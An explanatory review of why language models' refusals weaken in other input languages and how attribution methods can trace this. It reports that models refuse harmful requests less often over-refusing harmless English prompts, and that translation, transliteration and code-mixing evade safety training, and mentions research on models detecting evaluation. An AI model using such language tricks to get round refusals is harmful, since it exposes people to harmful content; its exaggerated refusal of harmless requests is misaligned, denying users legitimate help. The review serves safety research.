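# Explaining why a language model's safety behaviour changes with the input language: attribution and other interpretability methods

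## The language gap in refusal and what could cause it

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Companies that build chat assistants from such models train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud. Declining is called a refusal, and a response that gives the harmful content is called a harmful completion. The same request can get a refusal in English and a harmful completion in Yoruba, or in a sentence that mixes Hindi and English (code-mixing). The language gap is the difference in how often a model refuses the same harmful requests in two input languages.

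AdvBench, a widely used English test set, includes a request for a letter inciting violence against a group of people. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated this and 384 other AdvBench requests into 17 languages and put them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The model gave something other than a refusal to about 8% of the requests across English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French, and to 100% in Yoruba. It would therefore very probably have refused the letter request in English but, going by these figures, did not refuse it in Yoruba.

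### From prompt to refusal

Before a model processes a prompt, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary reflects how often each string of letters occurs in a large sample of text, so a common English word is usually a single token, while a Yoruba word with the same meaning may be split into several fragments that mean little on their own.

Each token becomes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. Attention heads move information between positions, so the words for "letter" and "violence" can affect the same vector even when they are far apart. Neurons work on one position at a time. A neuron becomes active when the vector there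 contains a certain pattern, and it then adds its own contribution. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again.

Chat systems add a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark where the answer begins. Anything the model has computed about the request must reach those positions to influence the first word of the answer, so researchers often examine the model's internal state there.

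Refusal comes from training, not from a separate component in this design. Developers take a model already trained on a very large body of text, show it harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjust its weights to make refusals more probable. They often add a stage that rewards answers that human raters or another model rate highly. Much of this safety training data is in English, so whether the model refuses a harmful request in Yoruba depends on whether the request produces internal states close enough to those that training linked to refusal.

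### How researchers measure the gap, and what distorts it

To measure the gap, researchers usually translate a list of harmful English requests, collect a model's answers in each language and have a second model, the judge, label every answer. The attack success rate is the share of requests whose answers the judge labels harmful. The gap is the difference in this rate between languages.

Two test sets established the pattern. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced MultiJail, which contains 315 prompts in each of ten languages and which later studies reuse. *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced XSafety and reported that all four models tested were much less safe outside English, with Bengali, Hindi and Japanese the worst. Safety research has nonetheless stayed centred on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues,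 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that even well-resourced languages other than English got very little attention.

Translation errors can distort measurements of the language gap. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, asked native speakers to rate 945 MultiJail translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The speakers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable faults in another 66. In one Bengali prompt, a question about stealing a car had become a question about warming one up, and in another, illegal drugs had become medicines. Explaining how to warm up a car is hardly a safety failure, yet only 43% of the answers to that prompt were scored as safe. Such errors seem to affect individual prompts more than averages, since translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in how much harder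 a particular prompt became in a particular language. GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 English originals as benign or mostly harmless, so some of the behaviour counted as safe is refusal of a reasonable question.

Automated judges also make errors, and these vary by language. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and partners from several governments ran a joint test, led by the Institute, of more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the test's automated judges diverged materially from human experts in several of the languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.2, with two human evaluators, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement averaged 0.96 in English, about 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese,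 and 1.0 in Swahili. Each language had only 30 answers, and the evaluators read most languages through machine translation, so the ranking of languages deserves little weight. The overall agreement, 0.87, is more informative.

A model that is good at a language can still be a poor judge of safety in it. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), the model with the best score on a Korean knowledge test was the worst judge of safety in Korean. Using several judges would help expose errors, but *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, found that many relied on just one.

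Some answers fit neither label. In Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, an account of work in progress, a volunteer team sent Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, harmful prompts that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian. Many answers came back in the wrong language, treated the prompt as a translation exercise or made no sense, and the team labelled these "confused". Around 30% of the original model's answers were confused, compared with about 44 to 45% in versions the team had fine-tuned in English. The original model would have scored 96% safe on a benchmark with only two labels, although it refused just 66% of the time.

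The scoring rule determines whether confused answers make a model look safer or less safe. The Tiny Aya calculation counts them as safe. Ifebi and colleagues count an answer as a success if their judge, WildGuard, does not classify it as a refusal, so a confused answer makes the model look less safe. They filter out answers that are very short, contain broken characters or are in a language other than English or the target, but a fluent reply that misses the point of the request would still pass. They also translate every non-English answer back into English for the judge, and they acknowledge that this step gets worse for very-low-resource languages. The Yoruba figure of 100% is best read as an absence of recognisable refusals. The share of answers that contained usable harmful content could be much lower.

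### What changes when the prompt changes form

The standard way to organise these results is by resource tier, which groups languages by how much training text exists in them. Minionese uses four tiers. The first contains English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French; the second, Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese; the third, Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili; and the fourth, Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese. Besides Llama, Ifebi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B. All three models refused most prompts in the first two tiers. Between the second and third tiers, the refusal rate across all forms of the prompt fell from 75% to 31% for both Llama and Aya, and from 88% to 50% for Qwen.

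A language's resource tier is only a rough guide to attack success, though. Hindi and Swahili are in the same tier, but plain translation into Hindi had an attack success rate of 15% on Llama, while plain translation into Swahili reached 96% on Qwen and 95% on Aya. *LinguaSafe* (2025) also reports large differences between languages with similar resources.

The benchmark's main contribution is to vary the form of the prompt as well as the language, with 385 harmful prompts and 385 harmless counterparts in every combination. Plain translation is the baseline. "Translationese" puts the text through extra rounds of machine translation, which change the wording but keep it in the target language. This raised the attack success rate from 14% to 51% for Korean on Aya, and from 15% to 48% for Hindi on Llama. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that the new phrasing weakens the detection of harm. The extra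 rounds may also have changed the meaning of some prompts, since nobody has reported checking each one.

Transliteration changes the script but keeps the pronunciation. It was the most damaging form for several languages not written in Latin letters, with rates of 97% for Chinese and 99% for Korean and Hindi on Llama. The rate was 0% for French, and 0% for Yoruba on both Aya and Qwen. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that this weakness depends on script, not the amount of training text. The Chinese, Korean and Hindi results fit that well. The Yoruba result is puzzling, because Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet and conversion should change little beyond its accent marks. Yet on Qwen the rate fell from 75% under plain translation to zero. Because such a small change in the text produced such a large drop, an artefact of the conversion, the back-translation or the judging seems at least as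 likely an explanation as script.

In the code-mixed form, only the words that make the request harmful appear in the other language, and the rest stays in English. The decline across tiers was much less steep in this form. Yoruba reached 62% on Aya and 82% on Llama, and Guaraní 42% and 46%. Since most of each sentence is English, a general failure to follow the prompt is a less plausible explanation than for a prompt wholly in Guaraní. But the few foreign words are the ones a model would need to recognise the harm. Ifebi and colleagues attribute the effect to a disturbance in how the model identifies the language, but leave testing this to future work. All three models have only seven or eight billion parameters, and it is not known whether the profiles hold for larger ones.

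### Models that are less safe in English

Zhang and colleagues found, in the largest of these measurements, that English is not always the safest language. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families at up to four sampling settings each, which made 61 configurations. From each configuration they collected ten answers to every MultiJail prompt in all ten languages, for a total of 1.9 million responses.

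A raw attack success rate mixes several things together: how cautious the model is, how tricky the prompt is and what the language adds. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Their model gives the probability that configuration *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L*:

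P(safe) = σ( α_i [ (θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The first bracket is the model's safety, with a general level (θ_j) and an adjustment for language *L* (δ_jL). The second bracket is the prompt's difficulty, made up of its difficulty in English (β_i), the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt (γ_L) and any extra difficulty specific to this prompt in this language (τ_iL). The factor α_i measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. English is the reference, so δ, γ and τ are zero for English.

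The equation alone does not determine γ and τ, because raising γ for Swahili and lowering every Swahili τ by the same amount would fit the data equally well. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 prompts on which behaviour varied least between languages and held their τ values close to zero. For the other prompts, they used a prior that keeps most τ values small but allows a few to be large.

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 from Grok, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Claude. Grok's attack success rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models more often showed the expected pattern, with Swahili or Javanese the least safe. The 61 configurations are not independent, since many are the same model at different settings, but the proportion hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues included each model only once (6 of 16).

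Grok's answers mostly rule out the explanation that it did no harm in Bengali merely because it failed to understand the language. Only 2.2% of the audited responses showed incomprehension, and after correction English was still 6 to 9 percentage points worse than the low-resource languages. The reversal also appeared on XSafety, again in 22 configurations, this time out of 53. Which companies' models showed it was less consistent, with eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones.

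Korean is a second case. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya et al., 2026) used professional translators and 1,235 tasks on national security and public safety, and found that models generally gave less harmful content in Korean than in English. Most of the prompts disguise the request, for example as role-play. Without the disguise, the Korean advantage shrank to a small one for closed models and reversed for open models. Disguises written in English may work less well in translation, in which case part of the apparent safety in Korean would come from the prompts rather than the models.

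The item-response estimates still show a language effect in the familiar direction. After allowing for the overall difficulty of each language, 44% of the prompts outside the fixed 40 were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17 to 27% in the other seven languages. The prompts with the largest gaps tended to concern physical matters such as theft and weapons. Native speakers reviewed a sample of 30 perfectly translated prompts with large gaps and thought that 12 involved a concept or framing that did not carry over culturally. Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, refusing a prompt on one attempt and answering it on the next, so studies that collect a single answer per prompt measure the gap with more noise. The equation describes only behaviour, so a large τ for a Swahili prompt is equally compatible with a model that misread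 the prompt and one that read it correctly and answered anyway.

### Four rival explanations

A request goes through several stages before the model refuses it, and a failure at any stage could produce the same attack success rate. Here, "understanding" means only that the model's internal states contain the request's content in a form that later computation can use.

The model may fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't understand it, perhaps because the tokenizer split the important words into fragments that were rare in its training data. If so, the model should also do badly on harmless requests with the same vocabulary and structure, and its answers should often be confused or off-topic. Its internal states should differ little between a harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart. A detailed and correct harmful answer is strong evidence against complete incomprehension,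 but partial incomprehension is harder to rule out. For example, the model may understand that a request is about cars but miss the word that makes it about theft.

The model may understand a request in another language without representing it as harmful. If so, it should be able to translate or summarise the request accurately and answer harmless questions on the subject well. But a probe, a simple classifier that reads harmfulness from the model's internal states, should separate harmful from harmless requests much less well than in English. Adding the missing harmfulness signal to those states should restore refusal.

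*Untriggered refusal.* In this explanation, the model represents the harm, but that representation fails to trigger a refusal. The probe should therefore work about as well in the other language as in English, while the separate signal that leads to a refusal should be weak even before the first word of the answer. Strengthening that signal should restore refusal, but strengthening the representation of harm may do little. This explanation also fits models that refuse less in English, because the amount of evidence needed to trigger a refusal could be higher in either language. Incomprehension cannot explain that reversal where the answers show that the model understood both versions, and it would be surprising if models recognised harm less well in English, the language they have seen most.

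*Lost refusal.* In another language, the refusal signal may be as strong at the end of the prompt as it is in English but fade as the model writes its answer. If so, some answers should open with a refusal or a warning and then supply the requested content, and the model's internal states should differ between languages only after the answer has begun. Intervening only on the prompt should also have less effect than maintaining the signal during the answer. Zhang and colleagues' judge used a scale with a separate grade for refusals that leak usable details, but their analysis merges this grade with full compliance as "unsafe". Studies that publish only an attack success rate have usually discarded this evidence.

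More than one explanation can be true at once, and the explanations may differ by language. A model could fail at different stages in Swahili and Guaraní, or in Chinese written in characters and Chinese written in Latin letters. The model's output can narrow down the explanations for a given prompt, mainly when an answer is confused or a refusal breaks down halfway. But output alone cannot show whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and did not refuse, because it answers the question fluently in both cases.

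## How input attribution works and how it is compared across languages

Input attribution scores each token in a prompt by how much it contributed to a chosen output of the model. Suppose a model refuses an English request but answers the Yoruba translation. If the English word that makes the request harmful scores high in favour of refusal and its Yoruba counterpart scores near zero, the word has lost its usual effect at some stage of the model's processing. The scores do not identify the stage, because a word can score near zero whether the model represents its meaning incorrectly or represents it correctly without this affecting the answer. Attribution therefore narrows down which part of the sentence to examine but rules out few of the possible explanations.

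The target is the chosen output, which must be a single number, f(x) for a prompt x, such as the log-probability of a refusal. Most methods also need a baseline, x′, an input that represents missing information. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that all these methods depend on such choices, and that researchers should report the choices along with the scores.

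### Four ways to score a word

The cheapest method is gradient times input. The gradient of f with respect to an input is the rate at which f changes when that input changes by a tiny amount, and the score is the gradient multiplied by the input's value:

score_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

If f is a weighted sum of its inputs, this product is exactly what input *i* adds to the total. A language model is far from a weighted sum, so the product only approximates that contribution, based on how the model behaves very close to the real prompt. Each token enters the model as a vector, its embedding, and the formula scores each number in that vector. Researchers have to combine these scores into one per token, for example by adding them up.

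The approximation fails where f has flattened out, a problem known as saturation. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Between the baseline and the input, f rises from 0 to 0.993, but most of the rise comes early and the gradient at the input is only 0.034. Gradient times input therefore gives the input a score of 0.034, although the input accounts for the whole rise. Saturation could distort a comparison between languages. A model that is almost certain to refuse an English prompt may have smaller gradients on it than on a Yoruba prompt that it could either refuse or comply with, and the English words would then look less important even if they matter more.

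Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The researcher picks a baseline, constructs a series of inputs along the straight line from the baseline to the real input, computes the gradient at each point and averages the results. The score is this average multiplied by the difference between the real input and the baseline:

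score_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i ] dα

In the saturation example, the average takes in the steep early part of the curve, and the score comes out at 0.993.

Integrated gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the change in the target between the baseline and the input:

Σ score_i = f(x) − f(x′)

This follows from basic calculus. At each small step along the line, the change in f is the sum of the changes due to each input, and the integral adds up each input's changes separately. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. If the target is −2 at the baseline and 3 on the prompt, the scores sum to 5, and a word with a score of 2.5 accounts for half of the rise.

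Occlusion needs no gradients. The researcher replaces one token with its baseline value, runs the model again and records how far the target falls:

score_i = f(x) − f(x with input *i* at its baseline value)

A prompt of 30 tokens takes 31 runs. Because the model processes the altered prompt, the score is the causal effect of that edit on the output. It is less clear whether this is the effect of the word's meaning, since the edit also makes the sentence unnatural.

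Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the inputs. Starting from the baseline, the researcher switches the inputs to their real values one at a time, in some order, and notes how much the target changes when input *i* is switched. The score is the average change over all possible orders:

score_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

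The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the target when only the inputs in S have their real values. The factorials give the probability that exactly the members of S come before input *i* in a random order. Shapley values also satisfy completeness, but they take a lot of computation. A prompt of 20 words has over a million subsets, so for most prompts researchers sample some of the orders, which adds noise.

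### A toy case in which the methods disagree

Take f = x₁ × x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). This resembles a request that is harmful only because two words, such as a verb and its object, appear together, when neither word alone would lead to a refusal.

For gradient times input, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 1, so x₁ scores 1. By symmetry, x₂ also scores 1. Occlusion gives the same scores, since setting either input to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients follows the line (α, α), where the gradient for each input is α. The average of α from 0 to 1 is 0.5, so each input scores 0.5 and the scores sum to the output. The Shapley calculation averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. In each order, the first input adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each input averages 0.5.

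These answers are all correct, but the methods measure different things. Occlusion measures how much of the output disappears after removing one input and keeping the other, and here removing either input eliminates all of it. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide a fixed total between the inputs, so two equally necessary inputs get half each.

The pattern changes if either word is enough on its own, as when a prompt mentions two obviously criminal acts. An example is the function f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which equals 1 if either input is 1.

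| Method | Both words needed: x₁x₂ | Either word enough: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In the right-hand column, occlusion assigns zero to both of the words responsible for the output, because either word is enough to produce it when the other is removed. A researcher who used occlusion alone might conclude that neither word affected the output.

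Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller than x₂ everywhere on the straight line between the baseline and the input, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

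In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues compute the gradient at *m* evenly spaced points, the last of which is the real input. In the toy case f = x₁x₂, each input then scores (m + 1)/2m, compared with an exact score of 0.5. One step gives 1, which is the same as gradient times input, while 5 steps give 0.6, 20 give 0.525 and 50 give 0.51. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total of the scores within 5% of the correct value, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off. A study of the language gap should do this for every language, because enough steps for an English prompt may be too few for its translation.

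### Why attention weights are a different quantity

Within an attention head, each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. A weight measures how much of the information at one position moves to another, but not what that information is or what later layers do with it. A head can therefore put a large weight on a word whose vector does not affect refusal. This makes the weights unreliable as importance scores, even though the model already computes them for each word on every run.

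Attention weights also don't depend on what a researcher wants to explain, whether that is a refusal, the language of the answer or its first punctuation mark. They are never negative, so they cannot distinguish a word that makes refusal more likely from one that makes it less likely. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to them because attention is only one route by which a word can affect the output. They were writing about an older kind of network, but the objection also applies to transformers, where neurons and the residual stream carry a word's influence forward too. Sarpong and Commey cite later work in which quite different attention patterns led to nearly the same prediction. Some attribution methods trace an output backwards through the attention layers, but they include the other components as well.

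### Choosing the target

One option is to explain the answer the model actually wrote. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, and any of the four methods can attribute this sum to the words of the prompt. This is a natural choice for a single answer, but it works badly for comparing an English refusal with a harmful Yoruba completion, because a positive score then means that a word made refusal more likely in English but compliance more likely in Yoruba. The scores would also reflect everything else about the two answers, including their topic, tone and language.

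The alternative is a fixed contrast. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, used one in a method for steering models towards more truthful or less toxic answers (they write its name GrAInS). For each prompt they took a preferred answer and a dispreferred one, and defined the target as

f(x) = log P(preferred answer | x) − log P(dispreferred answer | x)

They applied integrated gradients to this difference, added up the scores within each token's embedding, and selected the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring tokens. They used only 5 steps on text models. That would be too few for an accurate total in the toy case, but finding a few extreme tokens takes less precision than measuring each token's contribution. On a test of truthfulness, removing the tokens with the most negative scores made the model favour the preferred answer more strongly, and removing those with the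 most positive scores had the opposite effect.

For the language gap, the natural contrast is between a refusal and the opening of a compliant answer, so that a positive score means "towards refusal" in every language. If both answers are in the same language, the contrast also cancels the log-probability of answering in that language. For example, the log-probability of a particular Yoruba refusal is the log-probability of answering in Yoruba plus the log-probability of that refusal among Yoruba answers. The first term is the same for a compliant Yoruba answer, so subtracting removes it. If the refusal were in English and the compliant answer in Yoruba, this term would not cancel, and the scores would partly measure which language the model was likely to answer in.

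A model may refuse in words quite unlike the fixed answer the researcher chose, particularly in a language where it has seen few refusals. A translated refusal may also have twice as many tokens as the English one, and longer texts tend to have lower probabilities. Dividing by the number of tokens reduces this imbalance but changes the target, so the researcher should do it in every language or in none. Nguyen and colleagues report that a single reference answer still worked for steering when they had no pair, but a single answer would bring back the language nuisance.

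*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) examines which parts of a prompt lead a model to conclude that someone is testing it. Singh and Chaudhary instructed two small models, Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3 Medium, to label each of 300 prompts "Evaluation" or "Deployment", and used the difference between the two labels' logits at the last position as the target. A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token, before the model converts the scores into probabilities. Subtracting the same amount from every logit gives the log-probabilities, so the difference between two logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities. The target is therefore the GrAInS contrast for one-token answers.

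This works well when the instructions allow only two answers. In free-form answers, the first word may not show whether the model is refusing, because "I" can begin both "I can't help with that" and "I'd be happy to help". A researcher could instead instruct the model to label each request harmful or harmless, but the scores would then explain the label, and a model may label a request harmful and still answer it. Targeting the first word also misses cases where the model starts by refusing but complies later in the answer.

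### Choosing the baseline

The toy case also shows how much attributions depend on the baseline. With f = x₁x₂ and input (1, 1), changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the integrated gradients from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1). Only x₂ now differs between the baseline and the input, so it receives the whole attribution. Real models can be just as sensitive. Sarpong and Commey describe earlier work in which switching from a zero baseline to an average baseline reversed the sign of the attribution for most features of the same input.

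For text, the most common baseline replaces every embedding with zeros. Singh and Chaudhary used this baseline with 50 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it, though they acknowledge that a zero vector is not a valid input to a language model. They argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short embedding vectors, so a zero vector represents the least important input possible. This argument may be weaker for low-resource languages, where a word fragment could have a short or unusual vector because it rarely appeared in training, even if it is important in the prompt.

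The baseline also determines whether text outside the user's request, such as the markers that a chat system adds, can receive a score. Integrated gradients multiplies by x_i − x′_i, so any token that is identical in the baseline and the real input scores exactly zero. In their translation example, Sundararajan and colleagues used a baseline that blanked out every word but kept the start and end markers. Singh and Chaudhary's baseline appears to have blanked out everything, including their labelling instructions, whose scores they then discarded. Discarding those scores means that the rest no longer add up to the full change in the target. Blanking out the instructions also means that part of the path runs through inputs in which the instruction to choose a label has faded. For a comparison between languages, keeping the fixed text in the baseline seems better, because all of the change in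 the target is then attributed to the words that differ.

Padding and mask tokens are the main alternatives to zeros. Software uses padding tokens to fill out short prompts when it processes several together, and models normally ignore those positions. If the model does attend to a padding token, it has to process a vector that it may never have learned to use. A mask token is more suitable if the model was trained on text with masked words, as many older multilingual models were. Most chat models were trained to predict the next word, without mask tokens.

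In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) build the baseline into training. They trained their model, Steerling-8B, to restore random tokens that had been replaced with a mask token, at rates from none of the text to all of it. To score a token, they mask it and measure the change in the output token's logit, which is occlusion with a learned baseline. They argue that putting zeros, random words or arbitrary masks into an ordinary model shows how it extrapolates to inputs it was never trained on, not the role of the missing word. This is a serious objection to most attribution on existing chat models, where the language gap has been measured. Their solution is of little direct help for those models because it has to be in place during training. The model would also need to have seen enough masked text in each language for the baseline to mean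 the same thing in all of them.

If a benchmark pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart, an easier option is to use the counterpart as the baseline. The scores then show which tokens make the model treat the two prompts differently, and the same comparison can be made in every language. However, integrated gradients requires the two prompts to have the same number of tokens, which is difficult to arrange in a language whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces.

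### From token scores to a comparison between languages

The researcher first has to combine the scores within each token's embedding into a single score. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) show that the way this is done can greatly change the results. They had two multilingual models label pairs of sentences as consistent, contradictory or unrelated, then checked whether the attribution scores ranked matching words alike in English and in Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. They treated agreement between the rankings as a test of faithfulness and measured it with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. With gradient times input, the correlation was 0.72 when they used the length of each token's score vector and 0.06 when they used the average of its entries.

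The length of a vector is never negative, so this choice discards the direction of a word's influence, which is needed to study refusal. The signed sum in GrAInS and in Singh and Chaudhary's study keeps the direction. But a sum is the average multiplied by a constant, so it ranks words in the same order as the average, which agreed poorly. These results come from small classifiers on a different task, and the gap was narrower for integrated gradients (0.61 against 0.19). Even so, a low correlation between English and Yoruba scores is weak evidence that the model treats the languages differently unless the same method gives a high correlation where the model behaves the same way.

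The next step is to score each word by adding up the scores of its tokens. Averaging would make a word split into many tokens look unimportant. For example, four tokens scoring 0.1 each contribute 0.4 together, as much as a single English token scoring 0.4, but their average is only 0.1. With integrated gradients, adding the scores also preserves completeness.

Adding up fragment scores does not remove every effect of splitting. Suppose a refusal requires two words together, as in f = x₁x₂, and integrated gradients gives each word 0.5. If the first word splits into two necessary fragments in another language, the function becomes a product of three inputs, and each input gets one third. The split word then scores two thirds and the other word one third, although both are as necessary as before. Occlusion has a similar problem when the researcher removes fragments separately, because each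 fragment scores 1 and the word gets 2. Removing the whole word avoids this, as does a Shapley calculation that treats whole words as the players. These methods may therefore be safer for languages that the tokenizer splits heavily.

The researcher then has to match words between translations. Zaman and Belinkov used awesome-align, a program that finds corresponding words in a sentence and its translation. For each English word, they added up the scores of the foreign words aligned with it. In their German example, "8pm" corresponds to "20 Uhr", so its German score is the score of "20" plus the score of "Uhr". Each English word then has a score from each language, and the researcher can compare the two directly.

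This rule overcounts when one foreign word corresponds to several English ones. The Swahili word *ninakupenda* means "I love you". If it scores 0.9 and the aligner links it to all three English words, the rule gives each of them 0.9, for a total of 2.7. Dividing the score by three restores the total but gives "I" as much credit as "love". Treating "I love you" as a single unit in both languages is less detailed, but it avoids splitting a score that was only measured for the whole Swahili word.

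Some words have no counterpart in the other language. Korean has no articles and uses particles that English lacks. Under Zaman and Belinkov's formula, an English word with no counterpart gets a foreign score of zero, and a foreign word with no counterpart is left out. That zero looks the same as the score of a word that has lost its influence. It is better to leave unmatched words out of the correlation and report their share of the total score. If they account for 40% of the total score in one language, the correlation describes only the other 60%.

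Alignment is easiest for code-mixed prompts, since every word that stays in English matches itself. Transliteration also keeps the words in order but changes how they split into tokens, so it helps separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of translation. Alignment is probably hardest in low-resource languages, where the aligner has the least training text, and alignment errors there would look like differences in the model. Checking a sample of alignments by hand would help catch these errors.

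Raw scores are still not comparable after alignment, because completeness makes them sum to f(x) − f(x′), which varies from prompt to prompt. The difference between the English and Yoruba totals equals the difference in the target between the two prompts only if the target is the same at both baselines. It may not be, because a Yoruba prompt with 60 tokens has a longer baseline than an English prompt with 20, and a model may respond differently to 60 blank positions than to 20. Researchers can check this by reporting f(x′) for each language.

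To put the scores on a common scale, a researcher can divide each one by the sum of the absolute scores in the prompt. Scores of 2, −1.5 and 0.5 become 0.5, −0.375 and 0.125. Dividing by the ordinary sum would be risky because positive and negative scores can cancel to nearly zero. The average absolute share still shrinks as a prompt gets longer, from 10% with ten words to 5% with twenty. Singh and Chaudhary's measure of concentration partly allows for this by counting a percentage of tokens. The top 5% of tokens held about 70% of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. Counting words would be better for comparing languages, because 5% of tokens is 2 in a 40-token prompt and 6 in a 120-token translation.

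The saliency drift score is based on ranks, which avoid the problem of scale. Ranks need an adjustment for length too, since third out of ten words is not equivalent to third out of thirty. Researchers can divide each rank by the number of words or rank only the aligned words. A rank also doesn't show the size of an effect. Even if no word in the Yoruba prompt has more than a trivial influence on refusal, one of them will still rank first.

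## Studies that trace refusals and harmful answers to words in the prompt

### Trigger words in harmless English prompts

Researchers have also used attribution to study why models refuse harmless requests. For example, a model may refuse to explain the history of the Taliban just because the prompt contains the name. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) built a test set of such prompts and used three attribution methods to find the words that triggered the refusals. Their prompts are in English, but if the refusals depend on particular English words, a translation that replaces those words could also remove the refusal.

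The test set, XSB, has 340 safe prompts and 240 unsafe ones in 12 types, including figurative language, historical events and role-play. Language models drafted the prompts, and people filtered and corrected them. Some of the unsafe prompts are minimal edits of safe ones. For example, one edit changes strangling a tangle of Christmas lights to strangling a person. Each prompt has a "Focus" label listing the words that might cause a refusal.

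Exaggerated refusal varied widely between models. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of the safe prompts and Llama-3.3 refused 5.4%, compared with about 21% for DeepSeek-Coder and 27% for Qwen2-VL, a model that handles both images and text. Models were especially likely to refuse questions about the private details of fictional characters, and DeepSeek-Coder fully or partly refused 80% of them. However, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3 also refused fewer of the unsafe prompts than Qwen2-VL did.

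Yuan and colleagues ran the attribution methods on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and compared the highlighted words with the Focus labels. Accuracy was 0.82 for SHAP (which estimates Shapley values), 0.76 for integrated gradients and 0.71 for feature ablation (a form of occlusion). How good these figures are depends on what counts as a match. In a ten-word prompt with one trigger word, a method that highlighted nothing would score 0.9 if every token counts, while a random choice would score 0.1 if only the top-scoring word counts. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain, because Llama-3.1-8B complied with 91.6% of the safe prompts, which leaves only about 29 refusals to explain. The difference between SHAP and integrated gradients would be about two prompts.

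Agreement with the labels is a test of plausibility, because it shows that the methods find the words people expect. The repairs come closer to testing causation, because researchers change how the model treats a word and measure the effect on refusal. Yuan and colleagues tried three repairs using the words SHAP had flagged: telling the model to ignore the word, having a language model rephrase the prompt, and reducing attention to the word while slightly suppressing some of the model's output scores.

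All three methods led four Llama models to answer more safe prompts. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, compliance with safe prompts rose from 86.8% to 92.1% with the instruction, 96.4% with reduced attention and 97.5% with rephrasing. Compliance with unsafe prompts also rose, from 28.5% to 30.5%, 44.0% and 32.0% respectively. The flagged words therefore seem to contribute to justified refusals as well as mistaken ones, at least judging by the reduced-attention result.

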